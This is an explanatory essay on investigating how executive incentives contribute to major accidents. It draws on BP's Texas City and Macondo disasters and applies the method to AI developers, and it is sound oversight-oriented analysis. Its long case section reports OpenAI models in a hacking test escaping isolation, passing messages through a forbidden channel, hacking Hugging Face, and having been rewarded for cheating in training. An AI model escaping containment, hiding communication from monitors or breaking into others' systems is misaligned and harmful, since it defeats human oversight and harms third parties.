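# What an executive-incentive accident analysis of a frontier AI developer would examine

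## What investigators found about pay, budgets and boards at Texas City and Macondo

An executive-incentive accident analysis examines how the rewards and pressures on a company's senior managers contributed to a major accident, a rare event that does very large harm. An executive incentive is anything a senior manager stands to gain or lose from a decision, such as salary, bonus, share value, control of the company or standing among peers. The method comes from heavy industry. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, has the same features to examine: executives with pay and shares, budgets, release dates, a board of directors and safety figures that managers watch.

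Most of the template comes from two accidents involving the oil company BP, at its Texas City refinery in 2005 and its Macondo well in 2010. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, investigated both. For Texas City, it borrowed its approach from the inquiry into the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The Columbia investigators had complained that accident inquiries tend to stop once they find the "widget that broke" and the person nearest to it. The company then replaces the part, retrains the person and believes it has solved the problem.

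### The two accidents

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City restarted a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into it and let none out. The level gauge showed the liquid falling while the 170-foot tower was filling to the top, and a back-up alarm did not sound. Liquid spilled into the overhead pipe, the relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack. The stack was a 1950s design, and neither BP nor the previous owner, Amoco, had connected it to a flare, which would have burned the vapour off safely. An idling pickup truck probably lit the cloud. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the explosion killed 15 contractors in and around trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the base of the stack, and injured another 180 people.

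On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP leased from the drilling company Transocean, was sealing the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico before leaving it. Cement that the contractor Halliburton had pumped to the bottom of the well failed to hold back the oil and gas. A pressure test showed the leak, but BP and Transocean staff misread the result, according to the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) by the legal team of President Obama's National Oil Spill Commission. The crew then replaced the heavy drilling mud, whose weight had been holding the oil and gas down, with lighter seawater. The Chemical Safety Board (2016) found that oil and gas flowed upwards for almost an hour before anyone noticed. The blowout preventer, a stack of emergency valves on the seabed, did not stop them. Eleven men died, and the blowout caused the largest offshore oil spill in US history.

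### Two kinds of safety, two kinds of indicator

The findings on both accidents depend on the distinction between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety means preventing frequent, limited injuries to individual workers, such as a fall on a wet staircase. Process safety means preventing rare, very large releases of dangerous material or energy, such as the overflow at Texas City. Personal safety measures such as hard hats and handrails do almost nothing for process safety.

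Safety figures can also be lagging or leading indicators. A lagging indicator counts harm that has already occurred, such as the number of injuries in a year. A leading indicator measures the condition of safeguards before harm occurs, such as the share of equipment inspections a plant completed on time.

The recordable injury rate, a lagging indicator of personal safety, was the dominant figure at both BP sites. US companies calculate it by multiplying the number of recordable injuries by 200,000 and dividing by the hours their staff worked, which gives injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. At a site with 1,800 employees, roughly the size of BP's own workforce at Texas City, one more recordable injury, such as a sprained back, raises the rate by about 0.06. Because a corroding pipe doesn't affect the rate until it bursts, the rate can improve for years while the plant deteriorates.

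The Chemical Safety Board's later report, *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), lists half a dozen other sites where good injury figures came before a serious accident. The Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, had won a national safety award weeks before a heat exchanger burst in 2010 and killed seven workers. Because the list includes only sites that had accidents, it can't show that a low injury rate makes a disaster more likely, but it does establish that a low rate is no evidence against one.

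### Texas City

After BP merged with Amoco in 1999, its group chief executive set business units a target of cutting their cash costs by at least 25 per cent from 1998 levels by 2001. The head of refining told his executive committee that this was closer to a directive than a loose aim. Texas City's fixed cash costs (those that do not vary with output, such as salaries, training and routine maintenance) fell 23 per cent after inflation between 1998 and 1999. Managers cut spending on maintenance, inspection staff, training courses, fire drills and safety committee meetings, among other things. Capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by $33 million, or 45 per cent, over the same year. By the time of the explosion, the central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight. Managers had also not assigned a second operator to the control board, although a staffing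 assessment had recommended one for every startup of the unit involved.

The chief executive's order from London was only part of the explanation. The refinery's fixed costs had fallen 52 per cent between 1992 and 1999, mostly under Amoco, so BP was cutting a plant that had already been cut heavily. The manager of another BP refinery, given the same 25 per cent target, judged it unsafe after a decade of cuts and refused to carry it out in full. An analysis would therefore also need to explain why some managers complied and at least one did not.

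BP's managers had repeated warnings about the refinery's condition. In 2002 the site's new director, who thought the refinery "in complete decline", ordered a study and shared it with executives in London. It found more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and warned of a possible major accident. A follow-up study linked the state of the plant to ten years of falling maintenance budgets. That October the head of refining wrote that the business was in financial "crisis mode", and the manager of the section where the tower stood responded with more cuts but said safety should not suffer. In 2003 BP's auditors rated the infrastructure poor and described a "checkbook mentality", meaning that managers spent whatever money was available rather than asking for what the risks required.

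In March 2004 a furnace pipe burst and caused a $30 million fire. During maintenance, staff had found that the pipe was thinning but had not repaired it. BP's own investigators concluded that the "incentives used in this workplace may encourage hiding mistakes." Late that year the refining leadership in London asked for another 25 per cent cut to the 2005 budget, and the refinery's manager got less than half of the cut reversed. In January 2005 the Telos Group, a consultancy that had surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, reported that "production and budget compliance gets recognized and rewarded before anything else".

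The pay arrangements match what those employees described. BP tied managers' pay to performance contracts with weighted targets. Financial results and cost reduction carried the most weight, while health, safety and environmental measures typically made up less than 20 per cent. A separate bonus scheme, the Variable Pay Plan, covered the refinery, and refining executives in London approved the payouts. "Cost leadership" counted for 50 per cent of that bonus and safety for 10 per cent. For 2003–2004 the safety portion was based entirely on the recordable injury rate, and BP's method of calculating that rate counted a death the same as an injury. Neither the performance contracts nor the bonus plan included a measure of process safety.

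A change to the Texas City bonus formula provides the most direct evidence in either case that changing what managers were paid for changed what they attended to. The formula had once included the closing of process safety action items, which are the fixes that audits and hazard reviews call for. In 2002 the site closed 95 per cent of them. The measure was dropped from the formula in 2003, and by 2004 the figure was 79 per cent, against a target of 90. The Chemical Safety Board recorded that the refinery's process safety manager connected the two events. However, this is a before-and-after comparison at a single site, and the same two years brought a reorganisation and heavy cost pressure, so the bonus may explain only part of the fall. Items marked as closed may also not have been fixed, since investigators found many boxes ticked at Texas City for work that nobody had done.

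Praise, like pay, followed injury rates. In July 2004, four months after the furnace fire and two months after a contractor's fatal fall, the refinery's managers told the visiting head of refining that they had a "best ever" injury rate. (The Chemical Safety Board's Macondo volume attributes the phrase "best year ever" to BP's group chief executive. The 2007 account, which stays closer to the documents, has the site reporting it upwards.) Two more workers died that September, but BP still raised the site's bonus scores. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". The wrong measure also changed a decision at the top of the company. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining testified that the executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but held back because injury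 rates were improving.

The Telos consultants wrote that a manager's injury figures and budget counted for or against that manager immediately, whereas the consequences of skimping on equipment might arrive "on someone else's watch". Texas City had gone through nine plant managers since 1997, so a manager could defer maintenance and reasonably expect to have left by the time problems appeared.

The investigation's findings reflect poorly on BP's directors because of the questions they failed to ask, rather than anything they ordered. No director was responsible for checking the company's programmes for preventing major accidents, and none had a background in refining or process safety. A board committee on ethics and environment monitored safety, but the reports it received had passed through several layers of staff, each of which merged them with reports from elsewhere. Reports to senior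 executives and directors left out Texas City's three major accidents of 2004. British regulators had already told BP, after three incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, that preventing major accidents needed its own indicators and the directors' attention.

On the Chemical Safety Board's urgent recommendation, BP commissioned an independent panel under James Baker, the former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five US refineries. In January 2007 the Baker Panel reported significant process safety problems at all five and concluded that BP's reliance on injury rates had impaired its view of the risk. It also faulted the directors for not ensuring that management had an effective process safety system. The root causes of the explosion were outside the panel's terms of reference, although later writers sometimes credit it with explaining the accident, as *BP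 Rides and Fails Again* (2024) does. Its findings are therefore evidence only that the problems were not peculiar to one refinery.

BP disputed parts of the Chemical Safety Board's report, and the evidence in it leaves room for argument. Maintenance spending at Texas City rose by a third in 2003–2004, and an industry benchmark showed the refinery spending more on maintenance than others of similar size and complexity. The investigators answered that much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. That seems right, but it means an analyst can learn very little from a total budget figure alone, because a neglected plant can be expensive to maintain.

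### Macondo

After Texas City, BP must have known the difference between personal safety and process safety, but the Chemical Safety Board found the same pattern in the Gulf of Mexico. The individual performance plans it reviewed, for BP employees at several levels above the well, set goals for injury rates and compliance items such as completed training, but not for improving process safety. On BP's own 2009 scorecard for the Gulf, the rows for overdue plant inspections and completed assessments of major accident risk had no numbers. The scorecard also did not track "kicks", the unplanned inflows of oil or gas into a well that can precede a blowout.

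Cost goals were easier to find. A former vice president for drilling testified to "incredible pressure" to reduce costs in 2008 and 2009, while his own contract raised his production targets. His successor, who held the post at the time of the blowout, described specific cost targets that had cut the 2009 operating budget by about 10 per cent, but no process safety goals. The investigators had only the successor's word for the terms of his contract, because BP did not provide it. The former vice president also said that he had tried to keep his managers from pressing rig supervisors over cost and time. The evidence of pressure on executives is therefore stronger than the evidence that this pressure reached the rig.

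Transocean paid its senior executives a bonus that depended 70 per cent on financial results, 20 per cent on safety and 10 per cent on building new rigs. The safety portion combined the injury rate with a score for how severe each incident might have been and a count of dangerous dropped objects. None of these measured whether a crew could detect and stop a blowout. About seven months before the accident, the company's president, Steven Newman, complained by email that Transocean's supposed leading indicators were only counts of incidents and "have nothing to do with actually preventing accidents", but the bonus formula continued to use such counts.

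For 2010, the year in which 11 men died on the Deepwater Horizon, Transocean's bonus formula produced a safety payout of 115 per cent of target. The directors' pay committee used its discretion to set the injury-rate component to zero, which reduced the payout to 67.4 per cent, and the company told shareholders that it had had its "best year in safety". After a public outcry, Transocean's chief executive apologised and the executives gave their safety bonuses to the families of the dead. The episode is useful because the 115 per cent seems to have come from the formula as written, not from a miscalculation.

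Executives were visiting the rig on the day of the blowout, partly to celebrate its injury record. The crew had gone seven years without an injury that cost a worker a shift, according to Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)*. The executives also brought lessons from a personal injury on another rig. During their tour, the crew was preparing the well for the step that would let oil and gas into it.

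### Whether anyone chose money over safety

The best-known dissent came from Fred Bartlit, chief counsel of the presidential commission. He told a public hearing on 8 November 2010 that his team had yet to see one instance in which "a human being made a conscious decision to favor dollars over safety" (UPI, 2010). The wording varies slightly between accounts. In Snow's *Macondo actions did not sacrifice safety to save money, panel told*, Bartlit refers expressly to people onshore as well as at the well, and adds, "Nobody thought they were taking a risk."

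Newspapers treated Bartlit's statement as close to an acquittal of BP, and he complained that they had read too much into it. ProPublica noted that he told reporters "money enters in" when a rig costs $1.5 million a day to run. A commission spokesman explained that Bartlit had wanted to avoid blaming 11 dead men who could not respond, according to ProPublica's *Oil Spill Commission’s Missing Document Adds Insight to Gulf Investigation*. His team also had no power to compel evidence. These points don't make his statement false, and no later inquiry seems to have produced a memo or witness that refutes it.

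Bartlit's own final report, three months later, gives a better answer. In it, the National Oil Spill Commission's lawyers concluded that "understandable cost pressures drove decision making" at Macondo, and that poor risk analysis appeared to have biased decisions in the last month towards saving time and money. This is compatible with what he said in November, since nobody could knowingly trade safety for money if they didn't think they were taking a risk. It still needs to be explained why they saw the savings but not the risk.

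BP's procedures explain much of this. The rig's lease alone cost about $533,000 a day, so everyone could put a price on a lost day. BP required a rigorous outside review of a well's risks before each new planning stage, but not once drilling began. From then on, the team largely decided for itself whether to analyse a risk formally. Almost every decision the lawyers identified as a possible contributor to the blowout was made after drilling began. After the Deepwater Horizon took over the drilling in February, the team put only three decisions through BP's formal procedure for changes. It never formally analysed the plan for leaving the well, which it revised repeatedly in the final days.

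An email from the week before the blowout shows how hard it is to infer motive from documents. BP's team had decided to use fewer centralizers than Halliburton had recommended. These devices hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. "Who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine," wrote Brett Cocales, a BP drilling engineer, adding that a colleague was right about the "risk/reward equation". The phrase seems to refer to saving money, but Cocales later told Congress that he had meant pros and cons in general. ProPublica printed both the email and his explanation. Either reading could be right, but in both cases the team made the decision without formally analyzing its risk.

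Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who wrote books on both accidents, argues more generally that an organisation's culture follows from what its top managers attend to, measure and fund. The Chemical Safety Board adopted this point from him in its Texas City report. Hopkins (2008), in *Failure to learn*, compared Texas City with a 1998 explosion at a gas plant in Longford, Australia. According to *BP Rides and Fails Again*, he concluded that relentless cost-cutting at low-priority plants had left BP's managers chronically unable to act on warnings, however many they received. He later wrote about Macondo in *Disastrous Decisions* and, with Sarah Maslen, about bonus schemes in *Risky Rewards*.

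In Hopkins's account, cost cutting can undermine safety without anyone intending harm or knowingly choosing between the two. An executive sets a cost target and an injury-based safety target. Managers meet both by cutting inspection and training, and neither figure shows the resulting loss of safety. A few years later, an operator faces a broken gauge without having made any choice between cost and safety. If anyone made that trade, it was the people who designed the targets, and they may have believed they were rewarding safety.

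Such an explanation can fit any accident. Mother Jones' *BP Disaster was “Avoidable”* (2011) pointed out that seven of the nine risky decisions in the presidential commission's final report saved time, and that the commission declined to judge whether anyone had cut corners deliberately. These figures alone don't show that BP was biased toward saving time, because the commission picked the nine decisions for having raised the risk, and there is no matching count of the occasions when BP took the slower and safer course. BP did sometimes take that course. Bartlit, for example, thought it had stopped drilling nearly 2,000 feet short of its target out of concern for the well. The Coast Guard and the offshore regulator were less hesitant than the commission. Their joint report of September 2011, quoted in the Deccan Herald's *US blames BP’s poor decisions*, named "BP's cost- or time-saving decisions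 without considering contingencies and mitigation" as the main cause, a phrase that blames the missing analysis as much as the saving.

An investigator who takes both sides seriously will spend less time searching emails for an admission and more time examining the arrangements under which the decision was made. Five questions cover most of those arrangements at Texas City and Macondo, and an investigator can ask them about another company without assuming what the answers will be.

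1. On pay: how much of a senior manager's reward depends on financial results and how much on safety, and which safety measure actually moves the money?
2. On deadlines: what does a day's delay cost, who bears that cost, and does the company examine risk as strictly in the last days before a deadline as it did at the planning stage?
3. On resources: when executives cut or redirect money and staff, does anyone assess the effect on safeguards first, and what happens to a manager who refuses?
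4. On the board: which director answers for the risk of a major accident, and does bad news still look like bad news by the time it reaches that person?
5. On metrics: do the figures that managers celebrate describe frequent, limited harms, or the condition of the safeguards against rare and very large ones (for an AI developer, offensive answers as against loss of control over a model)?

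## How to trace an AI incident back to an executive decision

An investigator can put those five questions to a company at any time. After an incident the job is harder, because the investigator has to show that a particular incentive helped to cause a particular event. This requires tracing a causal chain in which the incentive influenced a decision, the decision left a safeguard weak, and the weak safeguard let the event happen. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure for preventing, detecting or limiting harm, such as a firewall, a program that monitors what a model does, or instructions that tell on-call staff when to stop a test.

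Investigators are safer starting with the incident and tracing its causes backwards, because the incident is usually the only part nobody disputes. Every company has incentives to save time or money, so anyone who starts from those incentives can connect them to almost any accident.

### From the event to the decision

The investigator first describes the event narrowly, with dates, and separates the harm that occurred from the harm that might have occurred. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's terms for this distinction, in which an AI incident leads to harm and an AI hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards deserve their own entries in the timeline because each one gave somebody a chance to act.

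Investigators would next identify which safeguard failed and how. It may never have existed, someone may have switched it off, it may have been running but too weak, or it may have worked and the people who received the alarm did nothing. These cases lead to different decisions and different people. A missing alarm suggests a problem with design or money, while a dismissed alarm suggests one with training, staffing or authority.

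The framework from Ezell and his co-authors is most useful at this stage. It covers AI agents, which are models that use tools such as browsers and code to carry out tasks, and sorts the causes of their failures into three groups. System factors are choices the developer made in training and building the agent. Contextual factors are conditions of the particular task, such as vague instructions or an insecure tool. Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes in handling the task, such as overlooking a crucial message. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions, the system has no filter to catch them, and an agent obeys them by sending a user's private data to a stranger. The missing filter is a system factor, the malicious page is a contextual factor, and the agent's failure to tell the page's text from the user's request is a cognitive error. To test explanations like these, an investigator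 needs complete logs of the agent's inputs and outputs, system documentation that includes recent changes, and details of the tools.

Ezell and colleagues take their approach from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace accidents from organisational practices down to an individual's mistake. They cite an aviation classification with four levels, the highest of which is "organizational influences". But their own list of causes starts one level lower, with training data, feedback, learning methods, system prompts and the code that connects a model to its tools. It doesn't include pay, deadlines, company budgets or boards. They say the list is incomplete, and organisational causes are easy to add because every system factor results from a decision that someone made or failed to make.

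One of the framework's examples is an update OpenAI released in April 2025 that made GPT-4o flatter users. The company suspected several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately. Under the framework, those changes are the cause, and the analysis can stop there. An incentive analysis would also examine who approved the update, what test results that person had seen, and what they stood to lose from a delay.

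Investigators need to establish who made the decision, when, what the options were and what information was available. The evidence consists of approval records, change logs, minutes, staff messages and any document that sets out who may stop what. Sometimes there was no decision because nobody raised the question. That omission belongs in the causal chain only if it was somebody's job to raise the question.

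A reasonable rule is for the investigator to keep going up the chain until reaching someone who could have strengthened the safeguard and had a real alternative. At Texas City, that means going past the operator with the broken gauge to the people who set the cost targets. Going further up than the evidence allows is also a mistake, so if an engineer had the authority, time and money to fix a fault and forgot, the chain ends with the engineer.

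Companies delete records of this kind. Ezell and his co-authors note that Anthropic deletes users' inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, but keeps them for up to two years when it finds a policy violation. They recommend that companies keep such data longer when an incident needs investigating. Staff messages and approval records need the same protection from the first day, because they are the only evidence of what the decision-maker was thinking at the time.

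The investigator waits until then to ask what the decision-maker stood to gain or lose from each option. An executive who delays a test may miss a target, but going ahead may lead to a public scandal, so executives have incentives towards caution as well. Contracts, bonus formulas and written goals are the obvious evidence of these incentives. The treatment of colleagues who made the opposite choice is often better evidence, because people learn from it what the company really rewards.

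An investigator who is 80 per cent confident of each of the three links in the chain, given the links before it, should be only about 51 per cent confident of the whole chain (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the investigator is guessing about the incentive, the whole chain remains uncertain, even with excellent technical evidence about the safeguard.

### Four tests for the incentive

The incentive must predate the decision. Companies revise bonus plans and targets every year, so the relevant version is the one in force on the day of the decision. The change to the bonus formula at Texas City meets this test because it came before the fall in completed safety fixes.

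The decision-maker must also have known of the incentive, or have worked under pressure from someone who did. An engineer may know that her manager wants results by Friday without having seen the chief executive's bonus terms. In that case, the investigator has to document each step by which the pressure passed from the chief executive to the engineer. At Macondo, the evidence of this was good at the executive level but weak at the rig.

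Investigators would also ask whether a different incentive would plausibly have changed the decision. They can't rerun the decision, so they have to rely on comparisons, such as whether the same manager decided differently in a month without a deadline, or whether another team with other targets kept the same safeguard running. An incentive that is always present, such as a general wish for the share price to rise, explains very little, because it was also present when the company chose the safer course. Investigators can also consider what a competent person with nothing at stake would have decided on the same information. If that person would have made the same decision, the incentive made no difference.

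Finally, rival explanations must fit the evidence worse than the incentive does. The main rivals are ignorance (the decision-maker didn't know of the danger), technical surprise (nobody could reasonably have known) and plain error. Evidence favours the incentive only to the extent that it is more likely if the incentive was at work than if a rival explanation is true. The investigator multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of those two likelihoods.

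Suppose an investigator is weighing two explanations for an incident, error and schedule pressure, and initially gives pressure a 25 per cent probability. The investigator then finds a message urging staff to restart a test today. If such a message is four times as likely under schedule pressure, the odds of pressure rise from 1:3 to 4:3, a probability of about 57 per cent. But people in busy companies write messages like that every day. If the message is only 1.2 times as likely under pressure, the probability rises to only about 29 per cent. The Macondo email with the words "who cares, it's done" is weak evidence for the same reason.

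An executive's ignorance of a danger is an alternative explanation to bad incentives, but the two are hard to separate because incentives can cause ignorance. Staff who expect no thanks for bad news may not pass it on, and the executive then decides in good faith without it. An investigator can't assume this happened, because if both knowledge and ignorance of a danger counted as evidence of bad incentives, no finding could clear anyone. The claim that incentives caused the ignorance needs its own evidence, such as an employee who tried to raise the matter and was discouraged.

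### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment, exchanged messages through a channel they were not supposed to have, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported that its own customers' data was unaffected. The incident did far less harm than a major accident, but it suits the procedure because the companies and outside researchers published so much about it.

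OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives most of the dates.

- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message channel and found instances of forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and to the message channel. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
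- 5 July: after the models' activity had knocked out a shared internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they knew of.
- 7 July: the hacking tests resumed.
- 11–13 July: the models broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed a security incident, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.
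- 19 July: an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led its staff to investigate and stop the tests.
- 20 July: OpenAI linked its models to the break-in and informed Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed its part publicly.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. The alert on 19 July concerned the models' activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure, and only the investigation that followed revealed the connection to Hugging Face.

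The most revealing entry is for 27 June, when, by OpenAI's account, responders already knew that models were using a shared service to pass messages. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the channel existed, or did not see why it mattered. So people in the company, apparently including its incident responders, had the information, but it hadn't reached the people who needed it. OpenAI's shorter public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), has no entry for 27 June in its timeline.

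### Reading the warnings without knowing the ending

The warnings look impossible to miss in a list like this partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something ended to overestimate how predictable it was. The list makes the bias worse because it leaves out the signs that turned out not to matter, which the staff on call in June saw alongside these.

The team saw models behaving like hackers during a hacking test, which normally produces some strange network activity. To judge the advice of 27 June fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts the team had received that spring, how many runs it had stopped, and how often stopping had turned out to be unnecessary. OpenAI has published none of these figures. The advice was ordinary if the team had looked into two hundred alerts of this kind and found them all harmless, but careless if this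 was only the third that year.

OpenAI's wording shows how easily a judgement about whether someone failed to act can shift. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its public account of the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The first wording means that an earlier response was possible, while the second means that someone failed to do what the situation required. Choosing between them requires evidence of the rule or ordinary practice that applied in June, which neither document provides.

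OpenAI now expects responders to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company wrote this rule because of what happened in July, so it would be unfair to hold the June staff to it. Investigators should instead ask what those staff had been instructed to do and who had written the instructions.

Hindsight may also make the fixes look more effective than they are. OpenAI uses programs that monitor the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but for its review of the incident, OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at recognising this type of behaviour, and monitors do better on incidents their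 designers have already studied.

The risk of hindsight bias does not excuse every decision, because the later warnings were much clearer at the time than the earlier ones. In late May a team saw odd behaviour of unclear importance. By 5 July responders had evidence of an administrator-level compromise and judged it serious enough to take the service down. An investigator can therefore question whoever approved the restart on 7 July using only what people knew that morning.

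To check whether the on-call staff's advice was unusual, the investigator can give experienced responders from another company the file as it stood on 27 June, mixed in with files from alerts that led to no incident. Without learning the outcomes, the responders say which runs they would have stopped. If most of them would have let this one continue, the investigator doesn't need incentives or any other special factor to explain the advice.

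### What the two investigations asked

OpenAI investigated the incident itself, with help from the security company CrowdStrike and other outside advisers. The technical report covers the models' activity, the software flaws, the first response, the reasons for the models' behaviour and the planned fixes. Most of the causes it gives fit Ezell and colleagues' categories. For example, training had sometimes rewarded cheating (a system factor), and the test contained tasks that may have been impossible (a contextual factor). OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

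In its public account, OpenAI looks beyond the models and names weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs" as a contributing cause. It also promises clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart. This cause is organisational, but only at the level of procedure. OpenAI does not examine pay, deadlines or budgets in the technical report. It mentions the board only in the closing paragraph, where it says the board's safety and security committee oversees the company's practices, and it does not discuss what the committee knew in June. However, OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the practices behind its response.

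The outside investigation was narrower still. OpenAI let in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) answers seven questions agreed with the company: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test contributed.

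OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Forlini gives the window as 7 to 13 July, which is closer to the evidence the three had, since they saw only one transcript from before the rebuild on 6 July. OpenAI's dates excluded the late-May sighting but included the advice of 27 June, though none of the seven questions concerned the conduct of OpenAI's staff. Wijk and colleagues agreed that everything beyond those questions was out of scope, including how well the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had investigated. They interviewed nine researchers and don't report interviewing any executives.

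A keyword search of their text would mislead an investigator, because the words "budget" and "deadline" come up repeatedly but refer to the computation and time a model had left for its task. The three discuss only their own incentives. In a footnote, they explain that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting. They stand by their conclusions, and the admission makes them easier to trust. There is no similar disclosure about anyone else involved.

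The two texts support each other less than their joint publication suggests. The three investigators did not see OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' text, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, to read the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their evidence on how the models behaved is still strong, because they had around 1,300 transcripts. The only evidence on the human decisions is OpenAI's own account. Its entry on the advice of 27 June is probably accurate, since the company had little reason to invent something that does it no credit. It is harder to judge what the company left out. For example, Forlini noticed that OpenAI's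 report omits the prompt its researchers gave the models.

### Which links are documented and which are blank

Five decisions or omissions left safeguards weak. The table separates what OpenAI and the outside investigators documented from what these texts don't cover.

| Decision or omission | Documented | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests without the safeguards used in products | OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability | Who accepted the risk, and on what assessment |
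| Not running the reasoning monitors on these tests | The monitors existed and covered many training runs and most internal coding | Who chose the coverage, and whether cost played a part |
| Late May: no effective escalation | An internal team saw the warning signs | Whom the team told, and what its members expected if they pressed the point |
| 27 June: letting the run continue | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop | Their reasons, their authority, and the cost of stopping |
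| 7 July: restarting the tests | Responders had rebuilt the service, and leaders had not grasped the significance of the message channel | Who approved the restart, and who was waiting for results |

The links from weak safeguards to the event are well documented. The links from decisions to weak safeguards are about half documented, with dates but hardly any names or reasons. The link from incentives to decisions is blank in every row.

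In the first row, OpenAI's stated reason for switching off its product safeguards is that a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks, and the company needs to know that before deciding how to protect a product. That is a safety purpose, which counts against a simple financial explanation. An investigator could still ask why nothing replaced those safeguards, and should look to the second row for an answer. Someone decided which work the monitors would cover, and OpenAI says it is now putting much more computing power into them. Whether anyone had turned down that expense before July is unknown.

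The restart of 7 July is the best candidate for the four tests, because it was a clear decision with a clear alternative. The facts do not fit well with the hypothesis that OpenAI hurried to meet a launch date. Tests like this one come before a product's release, so a late test could delay a launch, but according to Wijk and colleagues, about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A launch date could still have mattered if that model was helping to produce a later product, for example by generating training data. The investigators mention this possibility and say that it was outside their scope. Without evidence, an investigator should record it as an open question and not use it to support the hypothesis.

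Timing and knowledge can't be tested until somebody identifies an incentive, such as a target that depended on the results. The third test, whether OpenAI would have waited in early July if its incentives had been different, can't be settled by looking at what it did later. After 20 July the company did accept delay. It stopped work on the research model, paused some training of models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. But by late July OpenAI had a scandal to answer for and also knew far more about what its models could do, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the scandal from the effect of the new knowledge.

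Ignorance and technical surprise together explain the restart without reference to incentives. The leaders responsible for the response did not understand the message channel, and the models got out again through a flaw that nobody had known about, different from the one responders had just closed. The second escape was less surprising than it might have been, since the models had already found one way out. These explanations do not show why the leaders on 5 July lacked knowledge that responders had on 27 June. Incentives could have contributed to that gap, but so could a shift change, a badly written ticket or the lack of any rule about whom to tell. The last of these is close to OpenAI's own explanation.

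An analysis should mark a blank link as "not examined" until somebody produces a record. The blank is not evidence that incentives caused the incident, and it doesn't clear anyone either, because neither investigation looked.

Five records would fill most of the gaps: the approval for the restart, with names and times; the on-call instructions in force on 27 June, including whether staff could stop a run without asking; a list of earlier runs that staff had stopped, and how their managers reacted; the schedule for the tests and for anything that depended on them; and the goals and bonus terms of whoever approved the restart. Investigators may have to press for the goals and bonus terms. The Macondo investigators never got the drilling vice president's contract from BP.

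## How to examine executive pay and share ownership

The bonus formula was a sensible place to look for incentives at Texas City because a refinery manager lives on salary and bonus, but the founder of an AI company usually doesn't. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, received about $18 million for 2025. In November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the value of his holding fell by about $2.8 billion. An analyst who read only the pay table would miss almost all of the money that depends on Amodei's decisions.

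### What to collect

The analyst needs six kinds of record for each senior decision-maker, in the version that applied on the day of the decision.

- Salary, including recent rises.
- Bonus: the measures, their weights, who scores them, and what the company paid out in earlier years.
- Share grants. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, and a share unit is a promise of a share once certain conditions are met. The conditions matter most: staying for a number of years, reaching a market value, completing a stock market listing.
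- Total holdings, including shares in family trusts, shares already sold, and stakes in the company's suppliers and customers.
- Sale restrictions, with the dates on which they end.
- Clawback terms, which let the company take back pay after something goes wrong.

Since late 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to claw back executives' bonuses when the company has to correct its accounts. The rule applies to pay that depended on financial results or the share price, so it doesn't cover share units that an executive earns simply by staying. A safety failure doesn't trigger it unless the accounts were also wrong. An analyst should therefore check whether the company has added its own clawback clause covering safety.

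Listed companies publish most details of pay and share ownership once a year for a handful of top executives. Private companies publish very little. No company routinely publishes the pay terms of the research director or security manager who may have made the decision being examined, so the analyst has to ask the company for them.

### Turning the records into one figure

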